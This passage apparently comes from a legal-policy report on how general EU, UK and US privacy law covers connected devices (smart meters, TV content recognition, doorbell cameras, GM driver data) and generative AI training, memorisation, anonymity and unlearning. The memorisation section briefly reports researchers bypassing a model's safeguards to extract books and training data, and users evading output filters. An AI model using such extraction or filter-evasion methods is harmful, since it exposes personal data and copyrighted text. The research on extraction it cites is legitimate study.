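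The working party applied the rule to a pedometer. The owner installs a program that copies the step count to a computer at home. If the maker wants to upload the count to its own server, it needs the owner's consent under Article 5(3). Once the data are on the server, general data protection law governs what happens to them.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) extended this reasoning to connected products in general. Their examples of terminal equipment include connected cars, televisions and smart glasses. Under the guidelines, readings from a built-in sensor count as stored information, even if the device holds them only briefly. A maker that programs its product to send those readings to a server is "gaining access" to them.

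The rule applies directly to a device with its own Wi-Fi or mobile connection. If a device sends its readings to the owner's phone by Bluetooth, that step may fall outside the rule, but the rule applies as soon as the phone forwards them to the maker. The final version of the guidelines, from October 2024, made minimal changes, according to an update to Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023). Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on scope of ePrivacy Directive* notes that the rule covers any device with a suitable network interface, even while the device is offline.

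Under this interpretation, the maker of a smart thermostat gains access to the owner's equipment every time the thermostat reports a temperature. The maker probably doesn't need consent to use that temperature to run the heating schedule, because the owner asked for that service, but it probably does need consent to use motion readings to design next year's model. It can be fairly sure that Article 5(3) applies, but its engineers need to know which readings are "strictly necessary", and the EDPB expressly left the exceptions out of its guidelines.

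In comments on the draft, Lindholm Valo (2024) objected that connected devices very often have no screen or other interface through which the maker could get consent that meets the GDPR's standard. Hardware supply chains also often leave a company with no direct contact with the user. The objection is only partly convincing. An app can ask for consent during installation, though it reaches only the person who installs the device. The working party gave the example of a rental company that puts trackers in its cars. The rental company is the subscriber, but the device maker needs consent from the person renting the car, who may change every few days.

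The working party suggested printing a scannable code on the device or broadcasting a notice to nearby phones. Either method would help to inform a guest but would not show that the guest had agreed.

### What a reading every two seconds reveals

People may not learn much from even a well-designed consent request, because what a company can find out from a sensor depends heavily on how often the sensor takes a reading. For example, readings from an electricity meter that records a household's total consumption every half hour show roughly when the family gets up, goes out and goes to bed.

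An electricity meter that takes a reading every two seconds produces 43,200 readings a day. In these readings, a kettle appears as a jump of two or three kilowatts that lasts a few minutes, and a fridge as a small rise that repeats through the night. Many televisions use more power in bright scenes than in dark ones, so a film produces its own sequence of small rises and falls in the household's total power use. Anyone who has worked out the expected sequence for each film in a library can look for the closest match.

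In 2012, the German computer scientist Ulrich Greveler and colleagues tested whether a smart meter that took a reading every two seconds could reveal what a television was showing. Five minutes of viewing, or 150 readings, was enough to identify what was on the screen if other appliances didn't interfere much, so the method would be less reliable in a busy household. It worked on the tube and plasma sets of the time and on LCD sets that adjust their backlight to the picture. A half-hourly meter takes at most one reading in five minutes, so it can't identify the film.

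The data minimisation principle applies to both meters in the same words. It doesn't specify how often a meter may be read, so somebody has to decide that for each purpose. Half-hourly readings, for example, are enough for most bills. The working party advised extracting the result a service needs and deleting the raw data as close to the sensor as possible, ideally on the device itself.

Television makers can detect what people are watching directly, without inferring it from electricity use. Many sets have automatic content recognition (ACR), software that turns what is on the screen into a fingerprint and compares it with a library of known programmes. The National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026) explains that ACR works whether the picture comes from cable, a streaming app or another source. The software can capture the screen twice a second, according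 to Rijo's *ACR* (2026). Rijo's *One LG TV mapped 38 devices on the network* (2026) reports that one LG television sent 4 GB of fingerprints in a month and also mapped 38 devices on its network.

A month of television viewing can suggest a household's religion, politics or illnesses. Under the EU Court of Justice's rulings on inference, some of the viewing data may therefore be special category data, even though the television usually can't identify which family member was watching.

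### Televisions have a screen and still collected data unnoticed

Televisions have been hard to regulate even though they have screens on which makers can ask for consent, which suggests that the lack of a screen is not the main obstacle. American authorities have been bringing cases about televisions since at least 2017, when Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and New Jersey that it had collected second-by-second viewing data from 11 million televisions without properly telling their owners. The FTC relied on the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The settlement bound only Vizio, and other makers went on using the same technology.

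In December 2025, Texas sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL over automated content recognition (ACR) under its deceptive trade practices law, which let it go to court at once. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025) reports that the state gave the companies 30 days to stop before it would add more claims. Those claims would have come under Texas's comprehensive privacy law, which gives companies time to correct a violation.

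Texas did poorly in court at first. A judge refused a restraining order against LG, and the state dropped its claims four days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Defeats Texas TV Spying Claims After Paxton Withdraws* (2025). A court granted an order against Samsung on 5 January 2026 but withdrew it the next day, according to CyberInsider's *Samsung to update smart TV data practices following Texas lawsuit*. Samsung still settled in February and agreed to show clear consent screens. LG settled in May. It will add a pop-up notice and stop using ACR without informed consent, according to FOX 26 Houston's *LG to alert smart TV users of data collection*.

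A general consumer protection law changed how two large makers ask for consent, but users still have trouble checking whether their televisions follow their choices. Researchers at Northeastern University found that Samsung, Roku and Vizio televisions kept sending traffic consistent with automatic content recognition (ACR) after the user had opted out, according to *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026). The traffic was encrypted, so the researchers couldn't confirm what it contained, and the result doesn't establish that any maker ignored a refusal. An authority with the power to demand the makers' records could find out whether any did. By November 2026, LG was also facing new legal action over alleged spying through its televisions, according to TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work*.

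### Neighbours, guests and passers-by

Televisions mostly record the people who live with them, but cameras also record strangers, so the first question is whether the household exemption frees the camera's owner from data protection law. The leading case is the CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014).

František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera under the eaves of his family's house in October 2007, after years of attacks by unidentified people. It filmed the entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and recorded over old footage when its disk was full. Within two days, somebody broke a window with a catapult. Ryneš gave the recording to the police, and it helped to identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection authority whether the camera was lawful. The authority found that Ryneš had filmed people in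 the street without their consent, had not informed them and had not registered the camera.

The Court of Justice held that the household exemption didn't apply. It read the exemption narrowly, partly because the 1995 directive confined it to "purely" personal or household activity. A camera that covers even part of a public space points outwards from the owner's private setting. The ruling didn't make Ryneš's camera unlawful, and the court noted that the law could take account of the family's legitimate interest in protecting its property, health and life. The GDPR keeps the directive's wording, so the ruling is still the starting point for home cameras.

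In the EU, an owner whose doorbell camera films the pavement is a controller, who needs a legal basis for filming and has to inform the people filmed. An English county court applied the equivalent British rules in *Fairhurst v Woodard* in 2021, after a neighbour complained about Jon Woodard's Ring doorbell and other cameras. The judge accepted that security could justify the doorbell's video but found the sound recording excessive, because the microphones could pick up conversations well beyond the property. Woodard was responsible for this, although Ring's engineers had set the microphones' range.

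Newer features make the owner's position harder. In December 2025, Amazon's Ring began offering American customers "Familiar Faces", which recognises regular visitors once the owner has labelled them. An owner who uses it scans everyone who comes to the door, including couriers, much as a shop with a watch list scans everyone who enters. At launch, Amazon didn't offer the feature in Illinois or Texas, whose biometric laws name face geometry, or in Portland, Oregon, which restricts private use of facial recognition. This is fairly good evidence for naming technologies in law, because Amazon withheld the feature in those places before anyone sued over it.

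The household exemption is harder to apply to smart glasses than to doorbells because glasses move. The *Ryneš* judgment concerned a fixed camera that recorded continuously for security. A parent who films a child in a park with smart glasses also captures strangers, but so does a tourist with a phone, and few people would call either a surveillance operator. A wearer who records every journey to work seems much closer to the facts of *Ryneš*. The EU court doesn't appear to have ruled on where the exemption ends between these two uses of glasses.

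In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on body cameras that Stockholm ticket inspectors wore to film passengers. The transport company argued that it had not collected the data from the passengers, so it could rely on the GDPR's looser rules, which allow people to be informed later. The court disagreed, holding that people in front of a camera are the source of the data even if they do nothing, and that they are entitled to the essential information at the time of filming. A wearer of smart glasses who falls outside the household exemption would presumably have the same duty to inform people, and strangers can't learn who is filming or why from the small light that shows the glasses are recording.

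The maker can't rely on the wearer's exemption. The working party pointed out in 2014 that the exemption would seldom matter much for connected devices, because their makers and other companies systematically receive the data. In February 2026, for example, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that contract workers in Kenya were reviewing footage from Meta's glasses to help train the company's AI. Some of it showed people undressing or having sex. Britain's data protection authority said it would write to Meta, and in March buyers in the United States sued the company over its privacy promises. The buyers could point to advertisements they had relied on, but someone filmed in a changing room by another person wearing the glasses had received no promise and probably didn't know about the recording.

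### One car, several companies

General Motors (GM) sold cars with OnStar, a connected service that offers directions and emergency help. Its Smart Driver feature, which GM presented as a way for people to improve their driving, recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night trips. In a complaint announced in January 2025, the FTC alleged that GM also recorded some drivers' precise location every three seconds. GM sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or deny coverage.

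Many customers signed up at the dealership while buying a car. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that dealers earned bonuses for enrolling them. The state attorneys general also alleged that GM told more than 370,000 customers that it wasn't monitoring them when it was. GM later removed those customers from the programme without telling them, and allegedly didn't retrieve their data from the brokers and insurers. The programme ran from 2016 until 2024, when *The New York Times* exposed it and GM closed it.

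In January 2026 the FTC finalized an order that bans GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get express consent before collecting data from connected vehicles, with exceptions such as giving a car's location to emergency services. The order included no fine. In October GM agreed to pay $220 million to a coalition of 36 attorneys general, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of affected drivers at nearly 10.3 million, so the payment is about $21 per driver. Texas's 2024 lawsuit was still pending when GM settled with the other states.

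In California's case against GM, the best test of a comprehensive law, general wording covered data from connected cars without difficulty. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), GM paid $12.75 million in May 2026, the largest penalty so far under the CCPA. The state relied on rules on purpose limitation and data minimisation that took effect in 2023 and don't mention cars. GM had collected the data to run OnStar, kept it long after OnStar needed it, and then sold it to two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis, so they could build a driver rating for insurers.

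General wording did not, however, prevent GM from selling Californians' data from 2020 to 2024. The two brokers reportedly paid GM about $20 million for data nationwide over that period. Californians avoided higher premiums, probably because the state's insurance law forbids insurers to set prices from driving data. By restricting insurers, the law protected even drivers who had never heard of Smart Driver. Solove and Hartzog want privacy law in general to protect people this way.

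The remedies also show how hard it is to undo a sale once several companies have the data. California's settlement requires GM to delete most of the driving data it still holds within 180 days unless drivers expressly consent. For the copies it sold, GM only has to ask Verisk and LexisNexis to delete them. To compel the brokers, an authority would need a separate case against each. The GDPR goes further in principle, because each of these companies would be a controller with its own duties. The working party also doubted that a company's economic interest alone could justify such intrusive use of device data. But a European driver would still have to find out which companies had received the data.

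### Laws written for devices

The EU and the UK now have laws that regulate connected products by name. They deal mainly with who can access the data and how well the maker secures the device.

| | EU Data Act | EU Cyber Resilience Act | UK product security law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since September 2025 | Most duties from December 2027 | Since April 2024 |
| Main duties | Give users the data their products generate, and pass them to another company if the user asks | Design products securely and fix flaws, normally for at least five years | Avoid universal default passwords, provide a contact for reporting flaws, state how long updates will last |
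| Privacy | Leaves the GDPR and Article 5(3) in place | Limits data to what the product's intended purpose requires | No direct rule |

In 2014, the working party noted that device makers typically gave users only a simplified version of the raw data. The Data Act solves this problem, so the owner of a connected car can now have its data sent to an independent garage. But the act defines a user as someone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it for a time, or receives a related service, which excludes passengers and neighbours.

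More access to device data can also create new privacy risks. A landlord who owns the thermostat in a rented flat may ask the maker for readings that show when the tenant sleeps. The Data Act makes such requests easier, but it lets the maker hand over another person's data only if there is a valid legal basis under the GDPR, so the tenant still depends on the general law for protection.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a privacy rule for devices. It will make data minimisation a condition of selling most connected products in the EU, and will require makers to let users permanently delete their data. But the maker defines the "intended purpose" against which data minimisation is judged. A television company might claim that personalised advertising is one of the set's functions, so the fingerprints are necessary. Most makers will assess their own products. The act also leaves out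 cars, which have separate security rules.

Britain's law is narrower than the GDPR but much easier to follow. A maker of baby monitors knows without asking a lawyer that it can't ship every unit with the same default password. This rule stops a stranger from logging in with a password from the manual, but the law doesn't restrict what data the maker records or sells.

Security rules of this kind wouldn't have helped GM's customers, because GM deliberately sent their data to the brokers and could have done so with every transfer encrypted. None of these laws sets a maximum sampling rate for a meter or a television, forbids particular uses such as insurance pricing, or gives a passer-by a practical way to learn whose glasses are recording. On those questions, authorities still have to rely on the GDPR's general wording, the old rule on terminal equipment and, in the United States, laws against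 deceiving customers.

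## Does general wording cover generative AI models?

Unlike General Motors, which knew whose driving data it was selling, a company that trains a language model on web text usually doesn't know whose data it has. The GDPR doesn't mention language models, so the company has to work out from general terms whether it may copy the text, whether the finished model is itself personal data, and what it must do when someone asks it to correct or delete a statement. European authorities have explained in some detail when copying is allowed, but they are much less sure what a trained model contains, and nobody yet has an inexpensive and reliable way to remove one person's data from it.

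### May a developer copy people's posts?

Suppose a start-up wants to train a chatbot partly on a public cycling forum that goes back to 2006. One member wrote there about her knee operation, and another complained about a neighbour's drinking. The start-up can't realistically ask everyone for consent. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, it also can't infer consent just because the forum is public or its operator did nothing to block scrapers. It therefore has to meet all three conditions for legitimate interests.

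A developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot qualifies. A developer that hasn't settled on a use for its general-purpose model should at least explain why it is building the model, for example for commercial or scientific purposes.

The copying must also be necessary. The board accepts that a developer may train on very large volumes of data, but it asks whether a narrower collection, coded data or synthetic data (computer-generated text used in place of real text) would work equally well. That question is hard to answer because a developer can seldom tell in advance how much worse its chatbot would be without the text from one forum.

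Finally, the start-up has to weigh its interest against the interests of the people in the text. The board considers their wish to control their own words, and the risk that people will censor themselves if a model connected to a search tool can work out who wrote an anonymous post. A lot also depends on what they could reasonably expect. They can expect scraping for AI if a site is open to everyone and warns its users that others may scrape it, but not if the site forbids scraping and tries to prevent it with a robots.txt file (which tells automated programs which pages to avoid) and a test that only humans can pass.

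If the balance goes against the start-up, extra safeguards may change the outcome. For example, the start-up could let people object before it collects any data, or it could skip pages that require a login. Measures the GDPR already requires don't count as extra safeguards.

The board reaches a conclusion in two cases, and both are easy. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no protection against misuse, can't rely on legitimate interests. A developer can generally rely on them if it uses only freely accessible text that people have clearly made public themselves, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and publishes its sources. The cycling forum fails the first condition, because the neighbour didn't publish the post about his drinking. Most large collections of web text would fail it too, so the draft leaves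 developers to judge the ordinary case themselves.

### Notice, filters and sensitive data

The GDPR excuses a company from informing people individually if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The board applies this test to the dataset as a whole, looking at the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. A developer that copies two years of discussion in a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, has to write to each of them. The start-up probably doesn't have to write to the people in its dataset, which covers 20 years of posts under nicknames. It must instead publish a notice that lists its sources as completely as it can and describes its scraping program. The board also recommends a searchable list of the pages. Ines could use the list to check whether the forum is in the collection, but only if she has heard of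 the start-up and thinks to look.

Before collecting data, the developer should exclude sites used mainly by children and sites that clearly oppose scraping. Afterwards, it should filter out data with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers. The filters will work less well on a sentence about a neighbour's drinking, which has no fixed format but may be more private.

For sensitive ("special category") data, the board draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about people who wanted Google to stop linking to pages about them. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means after someone asks it to remove a link. The board thinks the same reasoning may apply to a developer if its processing resembles a search engine's, it collects sensitive data only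 incidentally, it can't readily tell which data are sensitive, and it takes measures to stop them from spreading. Those measures include filtering before collection, deleting sensitive data as soon as it finds them, testing the model against attacks and monitoring its answers.

The first condition is the doubtful one, because a developer can't remove a sentence from a trained model the way a search engine can remove a link to a page, which takes minutes. If the court limited the search engine's duty because the search engine could act on a request, the comparison helps developers less than the board assumes. The exception in the pending Digital Omnibus would make the comparison unnecessary.

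### The Cologne ruling on Meta

A German court had applied the same judgment more generously a year earlier. On 23 May 2025, four days before Meta was due to start training on Europeans' public posts after its pause, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to block the training. On a summary examination, the court found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive way to pursue it that would be equally effective. The posts were already public and search engines could find them. Users could object or make their posts private, and Meta had said it would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

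The court accepted that some posts would contain sensitive data about people other than the author. It relied on *GC and Others* to hold that the ban applies to such data only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove it. The EDPB's draft is stricter because it requires precautions even if nobody asks for removal.

The Cologne ruling gives the start-up only limited support. Meta was using posts from its own platforms, a situation the board expressly excluded from its scraping guidelines, and it could notify users through its apps. The cycling forum's members would get no such notice and would have no settings to change. The ruling was also interim, so a court that heard full evidence could reach a different result.

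### Objections from privacy groups and industry

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, told the board in October 2026 that scraping for AI training is "nearly always" unlawful and that the guidelines should say so. It also objected that the guidelines leave out data brokers who scrape for many purposes and sell the results. This omission matters less than it might, because a developer that buys a broker's dataset is still responsible for its own use and needs its own legal basis. But EPIC is right about timing, because many of the board's recommendations apply before collection, and by the time a developer buys the data, the broker has already collected whatever it wanted.

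EPIC's broader claim would be hard to reconcile with how authorities now interpret the law. The board confirmed in December 2024 that legitimate interests can support AI training, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, welcomed that opinion, as Euronews (2024) reported.

Companies object more to the work of complying than to the principle. In a commentary on the draft guidelines, the law firm Sidley calls them a practical step forward but finds that they don't resolve the "fundamental tension" between large-scale training and protections designed for individuals. Before it starts copying pages, a developer has to document its balancing test, justify each exemption and build filters, and it still won't know whether an authority would agree with the result.

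Developers that work in Britain have a second set of expectations to consider, which the UK's data protection authority, now called the Information Commission, published in October 2026. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson finds that these are broadly in line with the EU's but differ in the documents they require and in how they treat special category data. Britain and the EU still use nearly the same statutory wording, so these differences come from interpretation.

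### How a model memorises text

Training adjusts a model to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. If a passage appears many times in the training set, the easiest way to reduce the model's prediction error may be to make each token in the passage almost certain after the ones before it. The model can then reproduce the passage, even though none of the model's files contains the text.

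If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the whole passage about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 0.9 per token, that falls to about one time in 200, and at 0.5, to around one in a quadrillion. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation when a model repeats a long and unusual passage word for word.

In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University published *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave four commercial models, all since replaced by newer ones, the opening of a book and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4% before refusing to continue.

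Harry Potter is an extreme case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web, while Ines wrote about her knee once. A 2023 experiment by Milad Nasr and colleagues is closer to her situation. They spent about $200 querying ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. Nearly 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal details such as email addresses and telephone numbers. OpenAI has since blocked their method. The experiments show that models memorise some personal data, but a particular person can't learn from them whether a particular model has memorised theirs.

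### Hamburg's answer and the EDPB's

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model contains no personal data. It reasoned that no single token or weight contains information about anyone, so the model holds nothing comparable to a record. The authority knew about extraction attacks but thought that they would often take disproportionate effort, and that an occasional personal detail in the output didn't prove the model had stored it.

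If the weights aren't personal data, a company that merely stores them isn't processing any, and nobody can demand access to the weights or deletion from them. People keep their rights over what users type in and what the chatbot produces. The training itself must still comply with the GDPR, but a violation at that stage doesn't make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak. A compressed photograph also consists of individually meaningless numbers, and the law has never required personal data to be readable without software. The question is whether someone can extract the information. Hamburg's argument about the effort this takes is better, but it weakens as extraction becomes easier.

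In Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024 at Ireland's request, the EDPB treated whether data protection law covers an AI model as a question of fact. It held that a model trained on personal data can't be treated as anonymous in every case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data used in training directly from it, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must assess each model separately, looking at how the developer selected the data, limited memorisation and tested the model against attacks.

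Whether a model contains personal data affects what happens if its developer trained it unlawfully. Under the board's opinion, if the model still contains personal data, the authority must judge whether the original breach makes later use unlawful, and another company should make a suitable check of the model's origins before deploying it. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, so the earlier breach doesn't affect its later use. A developer whose training may have been unlawful therefore has a strong reason to argue that its model is anonymous. Euronews summarised the opinion more strictly than the board wrote it, as barring the deployment of unlawfully trained models.

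Courts have split over a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 London's High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store the images it was trained on. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data, but the Munich judges accepted that a text can exist in a model's weights if simple prompts make the model output it.

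### Anonymous for whom?

Neither Hamburg's paper nor the 2024 opinion dwelt on the possibility that the same model might be personal data for one company and not for another. The Court of Justice made that possibility hard to ignore in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors to comment. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each author's name with a code and keeping the key. Several authors complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

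The court held that comments expressing personal opinions relate to the people who wrote them. But according to *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026), it also held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. The comments might be anonymous to Deloitte if it had no reasonable way to learn who wrote them. The SRB still lost on the duty to inform people, because that duty arises when the data are collected, and at that point the SRB knew who the writers were.

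The EDPB built this into its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it adopted on the same day as the scraping guidelines. Under the draft, an organisation should first ask for whom the data are supposed to be anonymous, and then what each of those parties could reasonably do to identify someone. It can instead assume that every party has every capability. This is simpler and safer, but may lead the organisation to treat data as personal when the law doesn't require it.

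The technical part of the draft has three criteria: no combination of details should be unique to one person, and nobody should be able to link a record to the same person's record elsewhere or draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from the data. The inference criterion matters most for a model, because a model has no separate records. The board expressly applies this criterion to AI models, since a user can prompt a model with known facts about a person to obtain new ones.

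A model can correctly predict something about a person without failing the test. Suppose the start-up trains one model, A(D), on its full training set D, and another, A(D′), on D′, the same set without Ines's posts. If both models predict that Ines prefers steel frames, because most members of the forum do, the prediction comes from the population and not from her. If only A(D) can reveal her knee operation to a user, her posts must be the source, and the model relates to her.

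Nobody will train a large model again for every person in the data, but a technique called differential privacy limits the difference mathematically. For any set of possible results S, it requires that

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where D and D′ differ by one record and ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. The smaller they are, the less any one record can affect the model. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it trained this way, with ε at most 2 and a tiny δ. One record could therefore make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. Google's tests found no memorised text. But the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, and its guarantee covers a single stretch of 1,024 tokens, so it protects a person who appears in many documents less well. A developer can come close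 to what the board wants, though at a price few would accept for a leading chatbot.

### What the draft would mean for a model

Several of the draft's rules strongly affect models that anyone can download. If a developer is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify people in them, the data count as personal for both the developer and the recipient. Among thousands of people who download a model, some will know how to extract text from it. A licence that forbids them to try carries limited weight, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contract as equivalent to a legal prohibition. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, and expects AI agents to make such attacks cheaper.

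A technique counts as successful even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset. A dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data counts as personal unless its holder handles the parts separately, which nobody can do with a model's weights. Together, these rules seem to mean that a whole model could fall under the GDPR if it has reliably memorised data about just one person, although the board doesn't say this explicitly about models.

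By contrast, in another of the board's examples, someone infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation but is right about only one and can't tell which. That technique fails because it gives no confidence about any employee's salary. The same rule arguably covers a chatbot that produces a hundred plausible addresses for Ines, one of them real. But if it produced the real address in 95 attempts out of 100, a user would have good reason to believe it.

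When a company runs its model on its own servers, the result may depend on its customers' position. They see only filtered answers, so the weights are effectively anonymous to them. The developer has the weights and perhaps the training data, so it is much more likely to be holding personal data. A cloud company that hosts the model for the developer can't claim a more favourable position, because the draft guidelines assess processors from the controller's perspective. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) calls this striking, because the recipient in the SRB case was acting as a processor, a point the court wasn't able to consider.

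The draft therefore moves away from Hamburg's categorical answer without offering an equally simple one. The commentator digidata, in *Anonymisation After SRB*, welcomes the attention to context but considers the framework too burdensome to simplify much in practice. A large developer can pay a team to study who might attack its model and how, but a start-up that downloads somebody else's weights may lack the training data it needs to run the comparison the board suggests.

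### Correcting a false statement

People can ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data about them, but a chatbot's false statement may not correspond to anything the company stores. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it had generated a false claim that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering two of his children. The output also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

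The training data presumably contained no murder for OpenAI to correct. The model had composed the story from patterns, much as it does a true sentence. Hamburg's view that people's rights attach to the output works fairly well here, because the harm comes from the output. The EDPB's scraping draft also applies the accuracy principle to the results of training. A developer that expects its model to produce personal data must consider how to minimise false output.

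Correcting an answer is harder than suppressing it. In an earlier complaint, noyb reported that ChatGPT had given the wrong birthday for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could block the date only by blocking all information about that person. Web search has since eased the problem, because a chatbot can read a current page before it answers. By the time noyb filed Holmen's complaint, ChatGPT was searching for him online and no longer repeated the story. Searching corrects what most users see but does not change the model's weights, and it does not help people who have no accurate page about them online.

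Article 11 of the GDPR also excuses some developers from dealing with some requests. A company that can't identify a person in its data doesn't have to provide access, correction or deletion unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Ines could give the start-up her old nickname and a link to the post, but the neighbour, who may not know that the post exists, couldn't supply anything. But Article 11 doesn't affect the right to object, so a developer still has to offer people some way to object.

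### Deleting someone from the weights

If a model does contain Ines's post, the start-up has three main ways to respond to a request for deletion.

| Method | What the developer changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Removes the post and trains a new model | What other people's posts reveal about her, and copies of the old model |
| Unlearning | Adjusts the existing weights so that the model stops reproducing the post | Traces that later changes to the model can bring back |
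| Output filter | Adds software that blocks certain answers | Everything in the weights |

Retraining a model without a post is the only certain way to remove the post's influence, but training a leading model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more. No developer will do that for one deletion request. Developers replace their models often, so a sensible compromise is to delete the post from the training set now and leave it out of the next model, although anyone who downloaded the old weights would still have them.

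Unlearning is much cheaper but far less certain to work. In 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues presented tests of several unlearning methods that try to keep the rest of the model useful. The models still retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. That figure rose to 83% after quantisation, a common way to make a model run on cheaper hardware by rounding its weights to fewer possible values.

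Rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning because an unlearning program changes each weight very little, perhaps from 0.412 to 0.407, to avoid damaging the model. If rounding allows only steps of 0.1, both numbers become 0.4, and the rounded model is the same as if nobody had changed it. A developer that reports successful unlearning therefore has to test the versions people will run, but it can't test versions that others make later.

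*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, distinguishes between removing information from a model and preventing the model from producing it. Even if a model perfectly unlearned Ines's posts, it might still infer that she had an operation if other members had wished her a quick recovery. The developer would have to decide whether her request covers their posts too.

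Filters work immediately and leave the model unchanged, but they are imprecise. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, who had asked OpenAI to erase his data. Such a filter also blocks answers about anyone else with the same name. Determined users can get around filters, as the Stanford experiment showed on commercial systems with safeguards, and anyone running downloaded weights can leave the filter out.

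The EDPB seems to accept these limits for now. If a chatbot's answers contain sensitive data, its draft on scraping requires the developer to act immediately, for example by improving the filter. The draft treats unlearning as something to consider in the longer term, and as a possible alternative to filters or retraining if algorithms can one day guarantee deletion.

### Which answers are final

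Most of these answers don't bind a court, and the two most detailed sets of guidance aren't finished.

| Source | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| *GC and Others* (2019) | Final judgment about search engines | Courts and authorities across the EU; whether it extends to AI training is open |
| *EDPS v SRB* (2025) | Final judgment on coded data | Courts and authorities across the EU |
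| Cologne ruling (2025) | Interim ruling | Only the parties |
| Hamburg paper (2024) | Discussion paper | Nobody |
| Opinion 28/2024 | Final guidance | No court; an authority that departs from it can face a binding EDPB decision |
| Guidelines 02/2026 and 03/2026 | Drafts | Nobody yet |

Consultation on the draft guidelines on scraping and anonymisation closed on 30 October 2026, according to the EDPB's consultation page and the law firms' summaries. Neither draft was among the headline items the EDPB announced after its November meetings. The board took about a year to finalise its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which deal with the EU's law on online platforms. It adopted the draft on 11 September 2025 and the final version on 17 September 2026. At that pace, the guidelines on scraping and anonymisation would be final in July 2027, and Parliament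 and the Council might by then be close to changing the articles those guidelines interpret.

The joint guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the AI Act are further behind. The board confirmed in October 2025 that it was preparing them with the European Commission's AI Office. In March 2026 a Commission official promised not to wait for the pending amendments to the law, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*. In June the IAPP still thought a final version was possible by the end of the year. No draft appears to have come out for consultation yet, so a final version in 2026 now looks very unlikely.

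## What the uncertainty costs developers and data processors

Until the EDPB finalises its guidelines on scraping and anonymisation, developers have to make decisions without knowing exactly what the law requires, and many complain about the expense. Their complaints usually combine three costs. The first is the cost of compliance, because even a clear duty requires somebody to write the impact assessment or build the consent screen. The second comes from not knowing the duty, which adds legal fees and can lead a company to do more than the law requires or to drop a lawful product. The third comes from duties that differ between places, because the company has to maintain several versions of its product even if each duty is clear.

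Vague wording directly burdens developers and data processors only by leaving them unsure what the law allows, although it also lets authorities in different countries interpret the same law differently. A clear ban on facial recognition would remove that uncertainty just as effectively as clear permission would.

### A doorbell camera in three places

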